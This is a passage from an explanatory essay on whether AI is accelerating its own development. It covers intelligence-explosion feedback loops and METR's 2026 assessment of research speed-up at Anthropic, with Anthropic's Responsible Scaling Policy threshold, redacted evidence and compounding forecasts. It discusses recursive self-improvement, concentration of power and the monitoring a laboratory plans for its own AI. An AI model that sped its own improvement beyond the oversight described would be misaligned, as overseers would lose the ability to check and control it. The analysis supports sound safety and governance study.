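The last column refers to effective compute. Recent experience suggests that each thousand-fold increase in effective compute brings a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, software could provide about four such jumps and chip technology about two more. The paper calls its probabilities and limits very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

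The broader loops are more likely to accelerate for the same reason that an economy of machines grows exponentially. If robots can build robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, as long as raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth faster than exponential. Software research has no comparable guarantee of exponential growth. The chance of acceleration rises to 75% when the software and chip technology loops run together, and to 90% when all three do.

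The broadest loop is the slowest to start. A laboratory can test a change to a model's instructions in a day, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Robots would have to do mining, transport and construction as well, and robotics has improved more slowly than most of AI. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to come first and chip production last.

Davidson and his co-authors find three sequences fairly plausible. In the gradual sequence, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so an explosion starts only with the chip-production loop. It begins at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy sequence, software quickly improves about a thousand-fold and then slows, and the industrial loops drive progress later. In the rapid sequence, software improves at least a million-fold within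 months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in building chips and factories.

Erdil and Barnett's view is closest to the gradual sequence, and Yudkowsky's is closest to an extreme version of the rapid one. In the bumpy sequence, each side would be right for part of the time. When the burst ended, an observer might conclude that the intelligence explosion had failed, years before the slower loops sped up.

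The sequence also affects who gains power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely a group in the United States and perhaps a single company. If chip technology were also necessary, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence because they help make chips. A full industrial expansion would involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

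The third loop still counts as an intelligence explosion if the extra chips make AI more capable and the more capable AI builds chips sooner. An economy that used more copies of the same AI to produce more of everything would not count, however fast it grew.

### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how AI might progress from roughly human level to a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes, which could operate at the same time:

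1. Developers keep increasing compute, data and the size of models.
2. Researchers find a fundamentally different way to build AI.
3. Many AI agents work together and achieve more as a group than any of them could alone.
4. AI improves AI, in a loop that may or may not accelerate.

The third route is closest to the rival account. By dividing the work and specialising, the staff of a research institute can solve problems that its cleverest member could not solve alone. Agents might do the same on a far larger scale, either because someone organises them or because they trade services in a market, as Drexler suggests. It is unclear how much specialisation would help copies of one model. Today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from having different skills.

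Even if the best AI stopped improving, cheaper copies of it could transform the economy. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few laboratories can afford now, such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once.

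The paper calls this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with the machines that made cloth cheap. It requires costs to keep falling for years, but not AI more capable than today's. People could remain a bottleneck wherever today's AI cannot do the work. Companies might also spend the extra compute on larger models rather than cheaper ones.

For the fourth route, the paper distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. Systems could write better code and designs for their successors. They could produce proofs, tools and data that later systems reuse. Or they could divide work more efficiently and use what they save to specialise further. The paper compares the third way to human society, where Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food.

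A discovery with no obvious use in AI could contribute a little in the second way. Future models could train on the formal theories written for the Riemann proof, or look them up. That would probably make them better at mathematics, but it would help AI research only to the extent that mathematical skill carries over to it.

### Where superhuman invention fits

A discovery can contribute to runaway economic growth without making AI any better. In the example of machines that build machines, a steady stream of ideas was enough to accelerate growth because it raised each machine's output by 3% a year. Those ideas could concern welding, batteries or crop yields.

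Suppose AI stopped improving tomorrow but could already find better materials, drugs and industrial processes than any human team could. Companies would use it in every field where it was profitable, and decades' worth of inventions might arrive within a few years. This would not be an intelligence explosion, because the AI would be no more capable at the end than at the beginning.

The surge might also run out. If AI took five years to make all the discoveries within its reach, technology would reach a much higher level, and then progress would slow again. Growth would keep accelerating only if inventions increased the economy's capacity to produce further inventions, for example by making electricity and chips cheaper.

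In this account, a discovery's cleverness matters little. A proof that no mathematician could have found adds almost nothing to output, while a slightly cheaper way to make concrete, which a good engineer might have thought of, affects every factory and power station. Baumol's point also applies, since AI might design an excellent new battery in an afternoon, but the need for mines, permits and electricians would still delay the benefit. If AI and robots couldn't do that work, a large number of excellent designs would mostly make the remaining human jobs more valuable.

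Many superhuman discoveries in unrelated fields would be better evidence for the broad account than one spectacular discovery, because they would show that AI's abilities were general. They would still provide little evidence of whether machines could do the ordinary work that turns a discovery into output.

The two accounts make different predictions about the years before any explosion:

| | AI research leads | Broad automation leads |
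|---|---|---|
| What accelerates first | Improvement in AI software, while most of the economy looks much as before | Output in many industries, along with investment in chips, robots and electricity |
| How fast | Possibly within months of full automation, because training is the main delay | Over years or decades, because factories and power stations take time to build |
| How concentrated | A few AI companies, or even one, could pull far ahead | Many firms and countries supply essential parts |
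| What stops it | Ideas get harder to find, or experiments need more chips | Some essential work still needs people, or raw materials run short |
| What superhuman discoveries contribute | They matter if they improve AI or show that it can do AI research | They matter if they raise production in large parts of the economy |
| Evidence that would favour it | New generations of AI arrive sooner and sooner without a matching rise in chips, before most jobs change | Many workers lose jobs to AI and output per hour rises across industries, while AI improves mainly as fast as chips are added |

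## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI research speeds up before other fields do, the change should appear first inside the laboratories, where outsiders can hardly see it. Anyone assessing it therefore needs to know how fast a laboratory's models are improving compared with before, how much of any change AI itself caused, and whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. The third measurement distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a one-off gain, and it is the hardest to make.

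Two laboratories can both average twice their old pace over a year when only one of them is still speeding up. Suppose the first doubles its pace in January and stays there, while the second starts the year at its old pace and speeds up steadily to three times that pace by the end of December. Halfway through the year, the first is ahead by only three months of progress at the old pace, and by the end both have made two years' worth. If the first keeps its pace and the second keeps accelerating at the same rate, the first makes another two years' worth of progress in the following year and the second makes four.

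### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial German translation of the summary, lists what the company gave them: measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to its unreleased models.

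Three of those unreleased models matter a good deal to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These dates are too vague to show whether the time between generations was shrinking, and they don't show whether Model 2 helped to build Model 3.

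Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give rivals a roadmap.

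METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Outsiders can examine the argument from benchmark scores, but most of the rest is expert testimony. The experts didn't fully agree, since METR attributes the main conclusion to most, but not all, of the project's staff.

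### What the benchmark index shows

The public part of the argument is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

"Twice as fast" here refers to points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. If the same held for AECI, a laboratory that used to gain nine points a year was making the equivalent of a fourfold improvement in efficiency each year. At twice the pace, it gains 18 points a year, equivalent to a 16-fold improvement.

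METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts that curve-fitting cannot capture, such as whether the index measures the right things.

Some of the recent speed-up may be temporary. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he estimates that the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Suppose Anthropic used to gain ten points a year and has just gained 19. On METR's reading, the pace is now 19 points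 a year. On Ord's, about five of those points came from the jump, so next year's gain will be nearer 14.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a better answer. He grants that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that this explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Including them does make it hard to claim that the jump was the only change, but it doesn't rule out Ord's more moderate figure of 1.4.

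The choice of baseline is another weakness. The acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's early progress might have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 13 points a year rather than ten, a gain of 19 would be an acceleration of about 1.5.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for a year of old-style progress |
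|---|---|---|
| METR's fit to Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
| 95% interval for that fit | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 4.3 to 8 months |
| METR's broader range | 1.3 to 3 times | 4 to 9.2 months |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 4.1 to 10.9 months |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
| Ord's reading, with a one-off jump | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
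| For comparison, a year's progress in a month | 12 times | 1 month |

Every figure in the table is above 1, but even the highest is only a quarter of the pace needed to fit a year's progress into a month. On most readings, Chan and colleagues' definition (years of progress in months or less) would also require much more than a doubling of the pace.

The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so messier work may not have sped up as much. But METR thinks the index has sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's observation that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

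### How much of the acceleration AI caused

AI progress can accelerate without AI speeding up its own development. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves, some with a constant pace and some with a rising one, to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The arrival of this new method doesn't show that AI was doing the research.

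Reasoning models are a poor explanation for the acceleration METR found in late 2025, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, well inside METR's baseline period. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, which may have helped start the acceleration, but it does not think they explain why the acceleration has lasted.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and what remains public is mainly about timing and staff experience. The index turned upwards at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and staff in several areas reported large gains. One told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

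The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.18. On those figures, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposed a smaller share. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models. But researchers also use compute to test ideas, and if AI makes them faster, a sensible company gives them more chips to test the extra ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

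labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplied effective labour by 2.5 and the company multiplied its research compute by the same amount, software progress would also be 2.5 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour would account for 55% of the change and compute for the other 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's own result is also under half.

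His argument depends on what Anthropic did with its chips, since an incentive to add research compute doesn't prove that the company added enough. One could also reply that AI caused the extra spending by making research compute more valuable. That reply is reasonable when assigning credit, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the feedback can sustain itself, because a company that needs ever more chips to benefit from its AI will slow down when the supply of chips does. Tadepalli concludes from this that his result favours regulation aimed at research compute.

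Rodriguez says he had earlier checked METR's finding of an acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

### The laboratories' own figures

The companies publish many other numbers about AI's part in their work. They choose what to measure, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. It notes that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

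Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the figure into several standard economic models of how coding combines with other research work, assuming that today's lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The result depends on that assumption, which is doubtful because AI can write long-winded code at almost no cost. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

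The share of research that Claude "leads" had reached 26% by August. This measure is more relevant, although Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Chan and colleagues point out that a larger share need not bring faster progress.

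In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), however, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If the company's models were taking over research, one would expect them to get steadily better at tasks from its own researchers' work.

METR's later data cover only Anthropic, so they do not affect that point, but they do weaken any wider conclusion that AI research has not sped up anywhere. METR learned that most of the gain at Anthropic so far came from AI assisting people, and less of it from fully autonomous work. A model that fails to complete a research task by itself can still save a researcher days of work, so research can speed up even if scores on such tasks stay flat. Flat scores are a much better argument against the claim that AI can already do the research without people.

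### Why twelvefold productivity can mean a twofold pace

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than METR measured. The Indian Express describes informal polls and interviews in which staff using the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A figure like this needs a definition before anyone can test it. Ryan Greenblatt gave one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, when the claim was still fourfold. By his definition, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if, in exchange, every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

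Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that gains of this size are what a doubled pace requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets from one number to the other in four steps:

1. Capability comes from training compute and from better algorithms, and only the algorithms have sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, the algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If compute supplied only a third, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
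2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, the laboratory needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work, so the labour needed is now perhaps ten times what people would supply alone.
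4. Ten is close to the twelve that employees report.

"Labour" here means how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to putting every researcher inside a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. They would do a year's work in about a month, but a year's progress would still take about six months because the chips outside the bubble run at their usual speed.

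The first two steps explain well why the two numbers can differ so much. The agreement in the fourth step is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra says substantially more or less than ten is plausible, and if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli suspects, a much smaller gain in labour would have been enough. In that case, the employees were probably exaggerating.

Reported speedups are probably somewhat exaggerated. Someone who uses Claude to try ten ideas instead of one has done ten times as much, but the nine extra ideas were probably worse than the one they would have picked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such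 surveys.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic committed to a definition of when AI is dramatically speeding up its research. Cotra summarises the two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

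Anthropic's position changed quickly over four months. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe this work was twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. In September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

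By then METR had examined the August claim. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had described the acceleration as less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures.

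The figure of 1.97 is just under two, but the uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than 0.03, so it would make little sense for a company's security precautions to depend on the difference. Anthropic and METR also use different baselines. Anthropic's August statement, as reported by Benzinga, compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present pace with the past. With METR's 80% share, progress is 1.9 times its old pace but only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. A company could therefore deny that research is twice as fast as it would be without AI, while an outsider reported that it is twice as fast as it used to be.

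Cotra interpreted METR's assessment and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a newer filing, which Rodriguez describes, the company also said it had met the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do.

A laboratory that doubled its pace with AI's help and never sped up again would meet both conditions, so meeting them does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

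### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls compounding a reasonable default expectation, but it requires each new model to speed up researchers more than the last one did.

In Rodriguez's simple numerical version, two years of progress at the old pace take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. By METR's estimate, the first stage is already over. The other three would bring six years of progress at the old pace in about ten and a half months, and by the end the pace would be at least 16 times the old one. If the pace instead stayed at double, the same ten and a half months would bring 21 months of progress. The forecast also assumes that six years of progress at the old pace would be enough for superintelligence, which nobody knows.

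Cotra's simple model shows how much compounding demands. Suppose training compute keeps growing as before and used to supply half of all progress, and that compute for experiments doesn't speed up either. Leaving aside the extra difficulty of later ideas, the requirements are:

| Overall pace | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
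| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |
| 12 times | 23 times | 529 times |

Each doubling of the pace requires researchers to become about five times as fast as they were before. Employees estimated that AI made them about six times as productive with Mythos 5 and about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. These estimates are the closest thing to public evidence that the speed-up grows from one model to the next, and even at face value they show only a doubling. The naive extrapolation therefore requires either AI's help to grow considerably faster than employees say it has, or Anthropic to add chips much faster than before.

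The model could easily be too pessimistic because it treats a better researcher as merely a faster one, whereas an AI with excellent judgement might need far fewer experiments. It could also be too optimistic because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, which economists dispute.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in its current view of several bottlenecks, because that view changed more than once as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Finding no bottleneck means that progress need not slow down. It doesn't show that progress will speed up, although METR sees a substantial risk that it will. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further,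 and that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish interprets METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Several well-informed people changed their minds after reading the assessment. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Both men were responding to the same document, with the same parts missing, so their reactions are not separate pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz was less surprised and made only minor changes to his views, since the companies had been saying much the same for months.

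Another six months of data would help more than further argument about the last 12 months. The laboratory in the earlier example, which used to gain ten points a year, should gain about seven in the next six months on Ord's reading of the index. It should gain ten if the pace has doubled and stays there, and about 15 if the pace climbs steadily from two to four times the old one over that period.
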